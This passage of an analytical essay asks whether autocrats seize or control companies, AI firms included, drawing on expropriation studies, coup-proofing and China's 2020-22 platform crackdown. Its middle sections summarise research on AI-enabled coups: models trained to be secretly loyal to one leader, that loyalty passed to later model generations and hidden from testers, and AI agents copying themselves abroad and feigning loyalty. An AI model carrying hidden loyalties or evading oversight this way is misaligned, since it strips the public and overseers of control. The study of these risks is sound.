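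In 12 of 18 Latin American countries, at least one autocratic leader carried out large-scale expropriation of land, resource companies or banks between 1935 and 2008. The leaders who did so held office for a median of 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all autocratic leaders in the region. This doesn't show that expropriation kept them in power, because a ruler who falls after six months has little time to expropriate anyone. Six of the 31 expropriators on Albertus's list were Mexican presidents who served fixed six-year terms. Without them, the median falls to 4 years.

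The pattern may not hold everywhere. According to *Economic Nationalism In Latin America and Africa in The Twentieth Century*, many Latin American expropriations aimed to benefit the lower and middle classes, whereas African ones redistributed property among the domestic elite.

A ruler who gives seized property to new owners risks creating new rivals. Mexico's ruling party avoided this by giving peasants communal land with restricted property rights. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* argues that this held back growth but kept the peasants dependent on the regime, and finds that the government distributed more land in election years. In *Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps*, Albertus (2020) links restricted rights of this kind to authoritarian rule, using data from across Latin America for 1920 to 2010. A government gains a similar advantage when it keeps a company's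 nominal owners dependent on its permission.

### Personal rule and legal cover

*Personalist Property (2023)*, a draft paper on foreign-owned businesses between 1950 and 2010, finds no clear difference in property seizures between rulers whom nobody can restrain and rulers who answer to a party or a royal family. An unrestrained ruler can take what he likes, but he may also expect to rule for a long time and collect a share of investors' profits throughout.

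The paper examines 86 cases in which illness or accident removed a leader. It uses these cases because coups and economic crises could cause both a change of leader and an expropriation. Expropriation became more likely afterwards, but only where the leader had ruled personally. The estimated increase in probability was between 10.8% and 15.6%.

A company's political connections can stop protecting it, as happened to Fondel, a foreign company in Azerbaijan. Fondel ran an aluminium business jointly with the brother of Farhad Aliyev, the economics minister. In 2003 Ilham Aliyev, who was unrelated to the minister, succeeded his father Heydar as president. In October 2005 the new government imprisoned the minister and his brother. According to Fondel, officials began interfering in its operations that same month, and it eventually lost its investment. The government said that Fondel had invested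 too little. The minister's successor may also have been less keen on privatisation, so the motive remains uncertain.

Some rulers benefit from limiting their own power to seize companies. *Cooperative Autocracies (2018)* studies treaties in which governments promise to limit what they take from foreign investors. It finds that these treaties help leaders stay in office, and help autocrats more than democratic leaders. A ruler who needs investment may therefore be safer if investors trust him not to seize their assets.

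Without independent courts, though, a ruler cannot make a similar promise to owners at home. The American Economic Association's *The economics of autocratic legalism* (2023) describes how Dan Cao and Roger Lagunoff model the consequences. In their model, an autocrat would prefer to redistribute property to his favoured group once and then respect everyone's rights. Nobody would believe that he'd stop, so he proceeds gradually under legal cover. He nationalises the old elite's assets, which can be popular at first, and legal decisions then slowly transfer them to the new elite. This is inefficient because assets end up with the wrong owners and growth suffers.

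In Russia and China, the public share of wealth has fallen and the gap between the richest 10% and the middle has widened, as the model predicts. Ordinary market reforms could have caused the same trends, so they are weak evidence about rulers' intentions. Still, if the model is right, a lawful procedure is poor evidence that a seizure had an ordinary legal purpose.

### When rulers block a new technology

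A new technology poses a different problem from an oil field because it can make new people rich and powerful. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask why some nineteenth-century rulers resisted railways and factories that would have made their countries richer. A ruler who is sure of keeping power can tax the new wealth, but a ruler has reason to block the technology if it makes him easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect.

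A technology can weaken a ruler by enriching his competitors, as industry enriched the European middle classes. It can also make threats harder to predict. A ruler who knows which regions are dangerous can concentrate his troops there, but if a new industry might cause unrest anywhere, he has to spread them more thinly.

In the model, a technology multiplies output by α. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ if he adopts it and γμ if he blocks it, where γ is at least 1. His chance of survival is ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. The last term reflects the citizens' extra reason to replace a ruler who blocks, since his successor would adopt the technology. Holding office is worth α times as much after adoption, so the ruler adopts if:

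α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The table uses invented values. The technology raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1), and blocking it triples the ruler's advantage (γ = 3).

| Ruler | μ | Survival if he adopts | Survival if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to strong competition | 0.05 | 55% | 55% | 0.605 | 0.55 | Adopts |
| Partly secure | 0.15 | 65% | 85% | 0.715 | 0.85 | Blocks |
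| Very secure | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

An exposed ruler can't protect himself by blocking the technology, because citizens would punish him for the lost growth, and a very secure ruler has nothing to fear from it. Only a ruler between these extremes has a position that is both worth protecting and easy to lose. In an extended version of the model, rulers block more when holding office brings other large rewards, such as income from land. They block less when their workers are well educated, because the gains from industry are then larger.

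Foreign threats also make blocking less attractive, since a backward country is easier to invade. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Russia built only one railway line under Tsar Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855. But after Russia lost the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor started a large railway programme and freed the serfs. Industry grew quickly, and so did the unrest that earlier officials had feared, which culminated in the revolution of 1905.

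Japan's leaders industrialised the country without giving up political control. They came to see modernisation as a matter of defence after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. They strengthened the central government and left much of industry to a few wealthy families. These families owned the companies but worked closely with the government, which made them less likely to become its rivals.

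Acemoglu and Robinson describe their reading of this history as speculative. In their account, Britain accepted industry because its aristocracy was secure, while Russian and Austrian rulers resisted it because they feared being replaced. But without an independent measure of security, we could easily call a ruler secure just because he allowed railways. Acemoglu and Robinson call for such measures.

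Mahdavi's weakest rulers seize oil, while Acemoglu and Robinson's most exposed rulers welcome new technology. These conclusions are compatible because the two theories concern different kinds of weakness. Mahdavi's insecure leader needs money quickly to hold off challengers, and oil can provide it. Acemoglu and Robinson's exposed ruler faces citizens who will replace him if the economy falls behind, so he would gain little from taking over an AI company if that slowed its progress.

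### A worked example

The following invented illustration brings these considerations together. A ruler faces two dangers over the next few years. The company's owner may help to overthrow him, or a weaker economy or defence may bring him down. If the two dangers are independent, his chance of survival is:

Survival = (1 − risk from the company) × (1 − risk from a weaker economy or defence)

If the ruler leaves the company alone, the risk from the company is 0.10 and the economic and military risk is 0.05. Control without ownership reduces the first risk to 0.04 but raises the second to 0.08, because officials interfere with the business. Seizure reduces the first to 0.01 but raises the second to 0.20. The table also covers two other situations. In one, the company has grown stronger, so the risk from it rises to 0.30 if it is left alone and to 0.15 under control without ownership, but stays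 at 0.01 under seizure. In the other, foreign rivalry is also sharper, so the economic and military risk from seizure rises to 0.30.

| Situation | Leave alone | Control without ownership | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original company | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | **0.96 × 0.92 = 0.883** | 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792 |
| Stronger company | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.782 | **0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792** |
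| Stronger company and sharper foreign rivalry | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | **0.85 × 0.92 = 0.782** | 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693 |

The ruler does best by controlling the original company without owning it. Once the company is stronger, seizure is slightly better, but control would still be better if the second risk from seizure were 0.22 instead of 0.20. Sharper foreign rivalry then makes control the best choice again. Rivalry might also make interference more dangerous, but the second risk from control would have to rise from 0.08 to over 0.18 before seizure was as good.

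The ruler may also ignore the risk from economic damage if he expects the damage to come only after the immediate danger has passed. Seizure then gives him a 99% chance of survival even with the original company, compared with 96% for control and 90% for leaving it alone. Mahdavi attributes this short-sightedness to insecure leaders.

In practice a ruler has to guess these risks, and his advisers may have reasons to exaggerate them. The example also leaves out that an attempted seizure might provoke the owner into joining a plot he would otherwise have avoided.

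### Where oil misleads as a guide to AI

Oil companies are unusually well suited to seizure. A company can't take its wells away, so its bargaining power falls once it has paid to drill them. Political scientists call this the obsolescing bargain. The wells keep producing after the owners have gone if the state can hire competent engineers, and there is a world market for the oil.

An AI company also has valuable property that can't easily leave, such as data centres, and a government that seized its trained models could keep running them. But the models would soon be out of date, because competitors are only months apart. To build better ones, the state would need the company's researchers, who can leave or stop trying. It might prevent them from going abroad, but it can't easily tell whether a researcher has run out of ideas or is withholding them. The second risk in the worked example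 is therefore probably higher for an AI company than for an oil field.

Seizing an AI company may also bring in less immediate revenue than seizing oil. A company that spends more than it earns would cost the state money from the first day, and customers might leave if they didn't trust the new owner. This weakens the case for applying Mahdavi's mechanism, in which insecure leaders seize oil for immediate revenue, to AI companies.

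A ruler may not be after revenue, however. He may want the models for his police or army, or simply want nobody else to control them. A stagnant company could be good enough for those purposes, at least until foreign competitors moved too far ahead. A ruler has a lot to lose by seizing an AI company, which makes seizure less attractive, but he might still do it if he is frightened enough.

State ownership does not necessarily remove a rival either. According to Weinthal, Mahdavi acknowledges that some national oil companies become "a state within a state", as Angola's Sonangol did. A ruler who nationalises an AI company still has to appoint someone to run it, and so again faces the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

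## Could an AI company become a rival to the state?

A company has become something like a state before. By the nineteenth century, the British East India Company collected taxes and had a private army and its own system of government (Singh and Reuel, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, 2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the same company as a warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

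Rulers have traditionally feared generals more than any other rival. AI companies have no armies, but comparing their position with a general's helps show whether they could still threaten a ruler.

### What a general has that a company lacks

Plotters can overthrow a government with the support of only a small part of the army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, the AI researcher Tom Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. The book argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to persuade every unit that the others have already accepted the coup. They might seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or call the top officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.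 A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the others prefer the old ruler, because it is dangerous for soldiers to find out what their colleagues think.

A general trying to seize power starts with units that obey him, and other officers can believe he has allies. The head of an AI company has neither advantage. If he announced that he had taken power, no officer would have reason to think the rest of the army accepted this.

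The closest thing to a weapon that an AI company may have is the ability to break into computer systems. Amodei writes that the cyber risks revealed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved that AI models are now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He has an interest in stressing the importance of his company's product, but a model that finds serious flaws in the software of banks and ministries would worry any government. Still, a company that shut down a ministry's computers would not thereby make its officials obey.

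Hacking would be more useful to a company that had allies in the army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes plotters who break into military communications to make their success seem inevitable. Coup plotters have seized radio stations for the same purpose.

A company also gains power when the state depends on its product. If an army plans its operations with one company's models, the company may be able to restrict what the models do, change them in an update or withdraw them. A ruler who dismisses the supplier may lose the product too, whereas dismissing a general leaves him with the soldiers. The supplier may have set its limits for legal or ethical reasons, as in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, but a nervous ruler could see any refusal as a sign that someone else controls part of his army. One remedy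 is to buy from several companies. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the US Defense Department made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He thinks the political influence of AI companies is reversible, but that society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse and that company influence would make it worse.

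Unlike most generals, AI companies speak to the public every day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that some AI companies have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users and could use their products to brainwash them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that when AI systems select what citizens see before public institutions notice a new story spreading, the state's authority comes to depend on AI's power over information. A company that influences what millions of people believe about a protest can affect how many join it, and therefore how much danger a ruler faces from the masses. However, nobody has shown that a chatbot could bring down a government.

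Money is the most familiar of these resources, but estimates of it can mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, an anonymous participant notes that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The participant concedes that this may be a bubble. A high share price also does little to protect a company from a government, because investors may sell as soon as the government threatens the company.

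The speed of the companies' rise may worry rulers as much as their wealth. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that power had become concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". Rulers have had no chance to vet the founders of these companies the way they can vet an army officer, whom they can watch for thirty years before giving him a division.

Finally, a company can use its best models before anyone else does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that develop them, where some employees have privileged access. If these systems then speed up AI research, the leading company could get further ahead without outsiders noticing, whereas a general would find it harder to hide a new division.

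None of these resources would let a company seize power by itself today, but they would make it a valuable ally for someone with troops.

### How AI could replace the soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that future AI could remove the need for human allies. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, which surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Forethought identifies three risk factors.

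One is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would struggle to get their help in a coup. If robots replaced the soldiers, someone would have to decide whether the robots should obey the president or the law when the two conflicted. A president could plausibly argue that they should obey him because he is commander-in-chief.

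A chief executive whose AI systems already do the company's research could also try to seize power by ordering them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next, and eventually to the software in weapons that an army buys. Testers might miss it, especially if the company's AI was much better than theirs. Davidson suggests that controlling 10% of the weapons might be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, just as a few battalions can win when the rest of an army stays in barracks.

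The remaining factor is exclusive access. If everyone had the same AI, different groups could keep each other in check. But development costs may reduce the number of leading companies, and inside each company, access to the strongest models may shrink to a few executives or officials. They could use these models to plan a conventional coup, win elections and exploit legal loopholes, or design weapons that automated factories would build in secret. Forethought accepts that today the authorities would notice a private army long before it became dangerous, because building one takes many people and a long time.

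The three factors can reinforce each other. In one of the report's scenarios, the US government puts all advanced AI development under a single authority in 2030 and appoints a Dr Reeves to run it. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it build hidden loyalties into all later systems. The army buys these systems after rigorous tests. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

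Reeves is a state appointee. The report names heads of state and military officials as likely plotters alongside company leaders, so a government that takes control of an AI company may only change who can misuse its models. Putting every developer into one national project could make things worse, because nobody outside would have the expertise to check its systems for hidden loyalties, it would have no competitors to push it to share its best models, and the army would depend on a single source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that a state that wins the international race to build superintelligent AI may not stay stable, because whoever controls the system could carry out a "snap coup".

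Forethought uses "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do, to include executive coups, such as a president using loyal AI to dissolve the legislature.

Openly loyal AI would appeal to an autocrat because it could end the trade-off between loyalty and competence, giving him very able subordinates who never calculate whether to betray him. Robot soldiers would also mean that the number of loyal troops he can raise is no longer limited by the size of the community he recruits from. Quinlivan calculated that a community with Iraq's age structure would need more than 70,000 members to supply the 10,000 or so ordinary soldiers of one division, even if every man aged 20 to 39 served. But the ruler would have to trust the people who trained the AI, and he probably couldn't check their work himself, so their company would be more dangerous to him than before.

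### Safeguards, and whom they protect

The report proposes safeguards to stop anyone, including the head of state, from seizing power. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. Governments would ensure that no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Independent auditors would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security measures would apply even to the most senior executives. Autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that worked without relying on the AI's judgement.

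Other proposals would spread power among more people. Companies would share information about their strongest models with employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties. The armed forces would buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier couldn't give a plotter control of the whole army. Several weapons manufacturers would not be enough if they all used the same company's AI to design and pilot the weapons. The report advises against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government creates one, courts and legislators should oversee it, and a partnership with private companies would be better than nationalisation.

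These measures have drawbacks. A single project might be easier to protect from foreign spies and would have less reason to cut corners in a race with competitors. Sharing a dangerous capability also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

A determined leader could abolish many of the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own, and that many leaders might try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The point about contracts holds only if the leader doesn't control the courts. An autocrat would have good reason to adopt the safeguards that restrain other people, such as using several suppliers and auditing the AI for hidden loyalties, while insisting that the AI obey him rather than the law.

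### Why a company would probably lose

A government that acts in time has strong defences against an AI company. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and that only a few researchers can advance the best models. Police could occupy the buildings and detain the staff. Singh and Reuel add that a state could cut off a company's electricity, restrict its supply of chips, or use antitrust law to break it up. Companies can refuse to reveal how their models work or threaten to relocate, although data centres are hard to move.

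A state that seized a company's buildings might not capture every copy of its model. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. The largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage. An owner could escape abroad with a copy, but he would have trouble building its successor without the data centres and staff, so the copy, though valuable, would lose its lead over other models.

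Competition among AI companies also protects the state. A government that falls out with one leading company can turn to another, though rebuilding its systems would take time. Each company has a commercial reason to report a competitor's misconduct. This protection would weaken if one company pulled far ahead.

By the usual definition, a company's action is a coup only if people inside the state join it. Companies more often get their way by lobbying, or by making themselves too useful to punish. According to an earlier study cited by Singh and Reuel, large technology companies are unlikely to replace states, but their wealth may let them "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power". A company that did this would be a rival power centre, because a ruler can lose control of policy while staying in office.

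The case against an AI company becoming a rival to the state is strongest for AI like today's. It assumes that officials can see the danger while they still command more force than the company. Secret capabilities or compromised weapons would undermine that assumption.

### Could AI itself escape a ruler's threats?

The discussion so far assumes that a person directs the AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI agents could themselves become a danger to authoritarian states. These states rely on fear and loyalty, and Veitch thinks neither works on software. Police can't imprison an agent or frighten it into a confession, and it can move or copy itself across borders. An agent trained to express devotion to the Party only simulates loyalty. Veitch adds that automation may leave the regime with many unemployed and discontented citizens, and concludes that AI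 will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term.

The argument about loyalty is weaker than it looks. A ruler needs agents that obey reliably, even in situations nobody tested, and it makes little difference to him whether they feel anything. Veitch expects that training won't produce such obedience, while *AI-Enabled Coups* assumes in its first risk factor that it can. If Veitch is right, an autocrat's robot army might disobey him in a crisis.

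The argument about punishment is stronger, but the ruler still has some leverage because agents need chips and electricity, which people own. A ruler who can't threaten an agent can threaten the company that runs it, which gives him another reason to keep AI companies under close control.

### Coup-proofing applied to companies

Quinlivan's five elements describe how rulers protect themselves from soldiers. The table extends them to AI companies, which he did not discuss.

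| Protection against the army | Possible equivalent for AI companies | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted relatives and co-religionists in critical posts | Loyal owners, directors and managers | They may not understand what the engineers are doing |
| A second army | Several competing companies, or a state laboratory | A competitor can replace a company's product but can't stop a coup by force |
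| Security agencies that watch the army and each other | Several regulators and inspectors with overlapping powers | Inspectors may need the company's help to understand its models |
| Professional training for officers | Support for skilled engineers | Training shows officers how a coup could fail, but makes engineers better at building what the ruler fears |
| Money for all of this | Contracts, subsidies and access to chips | The money makes the company stronger as well as more dependent |

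A ruler may find it easier to place loyal people in a company than in an army. Securing an army requires filling hundreds of command posts, but a company may have only a handful of people who can approve a new model or cut off a customer. But a loyal director can't do much if the engineers hide things from him.

The comparison is weakest where it likens a second AI company to a second army. Syria's parallel forces could block Rifaat al-Asad's men in the streets of Damascus, but a second AI company can only give the ruler an alternative if the first refuses to supply him. It does little to stop a founder who finances discontented officers, so the ruler would still need police to deal with him.

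A ruler who interferes too much in an AI company can also discover the damage sooner than one who weakens his army. Armies rarely fight, so the extent of the damage can stay hidden for years. AI companies compete constantly, and their customers can see within months that a model has fallen behind. The ruler may still not find out if his officials are afraid to tell him.

### What should happen if rulers fear companies

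If fear of rivals explains how states control companies, the record should show five patterns. Some of them could also have other causes.

1. Control tightens as a company becomes more independent and reaches more people, even if it has done the public no new harm. A regulator concerned with safety would respond mainly to accidents, complaints or evidence of risk. Size alone is weak evidence, because a large company can also do more damage.

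2. Rulers move first against companies in media, finance and data. Media companies can help opponents organise, financial companies can pay them, and a company with detailed data may know more about officials than the security services do. An equally rich maker of furniture should have less to fear. AI companies may fall into all three groups as people use their models to find news, handle money and discuss private matters.

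3. Rulers keep several companies in competition and prevent any one of them from becoming indispensable. Ordinary competition policy has the same effect, so it matters whether the state also breaks up monopolies that belong to the ruler's friends.

4. Rulers prefer loyal owners and managers to able ones, and accept worse products as a result. This should be most visible where the ruler is insecure. Consumer protection gives a government no reason to replace a competent manager with an incompetent friend of the president, which makes this pattern especially informative.

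5. Control eases when the economy slows or foreign rivals pull ahead, because the ruler then has more to lose from a weak company. He should relax the rules that hold back growth before he gives up his power over appointments, data and what the company lets people say. If he gave up all of these together, fear of rivals would probably not have been his main reason for control.

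## What did China do to its platform companies between 2020 and 2022?

Before AI companies became so valuable, the most powerful private firms in China were its platform companies, which run large online services such as marketplaces, payment systems and social networks. Five of them, Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com, Pinduoduo and Meituan, had a combined stock market value of $1.87 trillion in 2021, equal to about 10.5% of China's GDP, according to City University of Hong Kong. They also handled people's money, conversations and personal data. From late 2020 to mid-2022, the government investigated, fined or restructured almost every large platform company, for reasons scholars still disagree about.

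### Years of leniency

For most of the previous two decades, the government had helped these companies grow. In 2011 the central bank gave Alipay, the payment service of the online retailer Alibaba, one of the first payment licences for non-banks. Alibaba later received approval to open a bank and sell investment funds.

When regulators did object, they often backed down. In 2015 the corporate regulator posted a paper online claiming that only 37% of the goods it had sampled from Taobao, one of Alibaba's marketplaces, were authentic. Alibaba publicly attacked the regulator's methods, and the paper soon disappeared from the website. The same year, JD.com complained that Alibaba was forcing merchants to choose between the two companies' sites. JD.com sued in 2017, but regulators took no substantial action until 2020.

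Officials wanted economic growth, and the regulators were weak. Three agencies shared responsibility for competition law, and one had only about a dozen people working on it. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, avoided many banking rules by describing itself as a technology company.

The leniency had limits. Hundreds of websites that matched small lenders with borrowers collapsed around 2018, and TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reports that regulators had largely closed the industry by 2019. One such site, Ezubao, had defrauded more than 900,000 people of nearly 50 billion yuan and set off protests. Since 2019, regulators had also been fining companies for privacy violations, often dozens or hundreds of companies at a time.

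In March 2018 the Party reorganised the state's regulators, which gave fewer agencies more power over each area.

| Area | Before the reorganisation | Afterwards | Main platform case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Central bank and three commissions | Central bank, with more power to draft rules, and two commissions | Ant Group |
| Competition | Three agencies | One agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation | Alibaba |
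| Data security | Cyberspace Administration of China, competing with other ministries | Cyberspace Administration, directly under the Party's Central Committee | Didi |

The Cyberspace Administration gained the most. It now served a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, China's leader, and no other agency could block its decisions on data.

The reorganisation made a crackdown easier, but it can't by itself explain why one began in late 2020, more than two and a half years later. Regulators spent some of that time preparing. The competition regulator started studying internet companies in 2019, and that August the central bank published a three-year plan that called for cautious supervision of financial technology.

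### Ant Group

By 2020 Ant did much more than process payments. Its two consumer credit products had outstanding balances of about 1.7 trillion yuan ($262 billion), and banks and other investors supplied most of the money. Ant used its data on shoppers to decide who could borrow, and earned fees, but the banks and investors would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. Ant also ran Yu'e Bao, China's largest money market fund, which had more than 600 million users.

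Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Investors expected the company to be worth more than $310 billion, and its offering of about $35 billion would have been the largest ever. The financial regulators disagreed about the listing. The securities regulator, which wanted to raise investors' confidence, approved it in only two months. The central bank was worried about Ant's lending, and in September it issued rules that would require companies like Ant to put their financial businesses into holding companies under its supervision.

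Jack Ma, co-founder of Alibaba and Ant, spoke at a financial conference in Shanghai on 24 October, the day after Ant priced its shares. In a translation published by the technology and business newsletter Interconnected, he called the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, "a seniors club". He argued that China's problem was hardly having a financial system, so it should worry less about the risks of one. He accused banks of having a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent only against collateral, and told regulators that they could not manage an airport the way they managed a railway station. He also quoted Xi twice to support his argument.

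A financial policy committee held an emergency meeting about a week after the speech, and Xi himself reportedly ordered a halt to the listing. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. Fortune (2020) reported that the regulators warned them Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks. The regulators also published draft rules for online lending that day. On 3 November, ten days after the speech, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the meeting with regulators and the changing rules meant that Ant might no longer qualify to list. Hong Kong's half of the offering stopped too, and investors got their money back. Ma stayed out of public view for months.

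Ant then had to change its business. In December the regulators accused it of weak corporate governance, exploiting gaps between regulations, using its market position to exclude competitors, and harming consumers. The People’s Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* sets out their demands, which grew into a detailed plan by April 2021. As a central bank statement translated in Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021) explains, Ant agreed to:

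- stop steering Alipay users towards its loans when they paid for something;
- end its "information monopoly" by running its credit-scoring business under a licence and collecting only the data it needed;
- apply to become a financial holding company, which would place all its financial businesses under the regulators;
- reduce the risks in its lending, insurance and investment businesses;
- shrink Yu'e Bao.

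Most of these measures are recognisable financial regulation, similar to what a central bank in a democracy might ask for. The treatment of data went further. TechNode cited a Wall Street Journal report that Ant was discussing how to share its data with a state-backed credit-rating company, which regulators had wanted for years. The restructuring cost Ant's shareholders far more than a fine would have. The investment firm Fidelity estimated that it would cut Ant's value by about $150 billion, roughly half the valuation investors had expected before the listing collapsed.

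### Alibaba

In December 2020 the competition regulator began investigating Alibaba for demanding that merchants sell only on its sites. Alibaba punished those who refused by making their shops hard to find in searches or temporarily suspending their accounts. JD.com had complained about this practice, which merchants called "choose one of two", five years earlier.

In February 2021, while the investigation was under way, the regulator finalised guidelines on how competition law applied to platforms. They covered exclusive dealing and extended merger review to the offshore ownership structures that most big Chinese internet companies used. On 10 April the regulator announced that Alibaba had abused a dominant position in online retail. It ordered the company to end the abuse and fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), equal to 4% of its domestic sales in 2019.

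This was the largest fine in the history of Chinese competition law, but not an especially high percentage of sales. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid 8% and the packaging company Tetra Pak 7%. The firm suggests that Alibaba may have paid less because it cooperated. The investigation took four months, compared with fifteen for Qualcomm. According to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, Alibaba's executives did not expect the fine or the end of exclusivity to affect the business materially. However, the regulator also sent the company a letter with wider instructions on how to behave.

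The regulator published a long decision with its evidence and legal reasoning, so outsiders could check whether the case against Alibaba made sense. Other countries also punish exclusive dealing by dominant companies. JD.com's complaints show that the problem was real and that officials had known about it for years.

### Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. In the weeks before, the Cyberspace Administration had urged it to wait and examine its data security, because officials feared that foreigners might gain access to Didi's data. Two days after the listing, the agency announced a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Within a month the company had lost $38 billion in market value, and in June 2022 it left the New York exchange.

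On 21 July 2022, after a year of investigation, the agency fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The announcement, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022), listed sixteen violations going back to June 2015. Didi had taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and collected 107 million items of facial recognition data without a good reason. It had also stored the identity numbers of almost 58 million drivers without encrypting them.

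Didi's $1.2 billion fine was slightly below the legal maximum. Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022) put the company's 2021 revenue at 178 billion yuan, which makes the fine about 4.5% of revenue. The maximum was 5%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). The privacy law that set this maximum took effect in November 2021, four months after the review of Didi began. Critics objected that the Cyberspace Administration of China was applying the law to earlier conduct, but the agency maintained that the violations had never stopped.

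The agency published much less about Didi than the competition regulator had about Alibaba. It said it had also found data practices that seriously affected national security, but it kept the details secret. It accused Didi of "feigning compliance" with regulators' demands. The privacy violations, if the figures are right, would justify a penalty in many countries. Nobody outside the government can judge the security findings, although national security was the stated reason for the review.

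### Tencent, Meituan, tutoring and games

By June 2021 TechNode had counted 29 enforcement actions against technology companies, 18 of them under competition law. Several concerned Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and is the country's largest games company. It paid small fines for buying companies without telling regulators, and in July the competition regulator made it give up most of its exclusive music licences. In October the regulator fined the food delivery company Meituan 3.44 billion yuan, or 3% of its domestic sales in 2020, for exclusive dealing of the same kind as Alibaba's.

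These cases belong to the same campaign as Alibaba's. The same agency brought them under the same law and guidelines, against companies with similar business models.

Other companies changed without any public case against them, so counting penalties leaves out part of what happened. Tencent and JD.com's financial arm prepared to restructure their lending and payment businesses along the lines of Ant's plan.

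It is harder to tell whether the action against tutoring companies was part of the platform campaign. In spring 2021 the competition regulator fined two online tutoring companies 2.5 million yuan each for unfair competition, which was a minor part of that campaign. But in July the government banned companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects to schoolchildren outside school hours. The ban covered neighbourhood classrooms as well as apps, and it came from education officials who wanted to reduce pressure on families. Fortune (2021) lists both platforms and tutoring among the sectors that the government's new Five-Year Plan had marked for tighter control. The list also includes property speculation and heavily polluting projects, so it is weak evidence that platforms and tutoring were targets of a single campaign.

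The measures on games resemble the tutoring ban. In August 2021 the government limited children to one hour of online games a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, tightening limits that dated from 2019. It also approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022. These measures hurt Tencent, but they covered every games company, including small ones with no influence.

The finance, competition and data cases are best treated as one campaign, and the tutoring and games rules as social policies that ran alongside it. The campaign's main targets were then a small number of very large companies, whereas including the tutoring rules would make the government look hostile to private business in general.

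### What the crackdown cost

China's platform companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to estimates. The crackdown did not cause all of this loss. Technology share prices also fell in the United States in 2022, and investors worried that American regulators would expel Chinese companies from US exchanges. Some losses are easier to attribute to the crackdown because of their timing, such as the $38 billion that Didi lost in the month after its review began.

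*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, examines what happened to new companies. It compares 41 industries in which the big platforms had been heavily involved with 127 in which they had not, from 2020 to 2022. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, any gap that opened after the competition guidelines of February 2021 measures the effect of the new policy.

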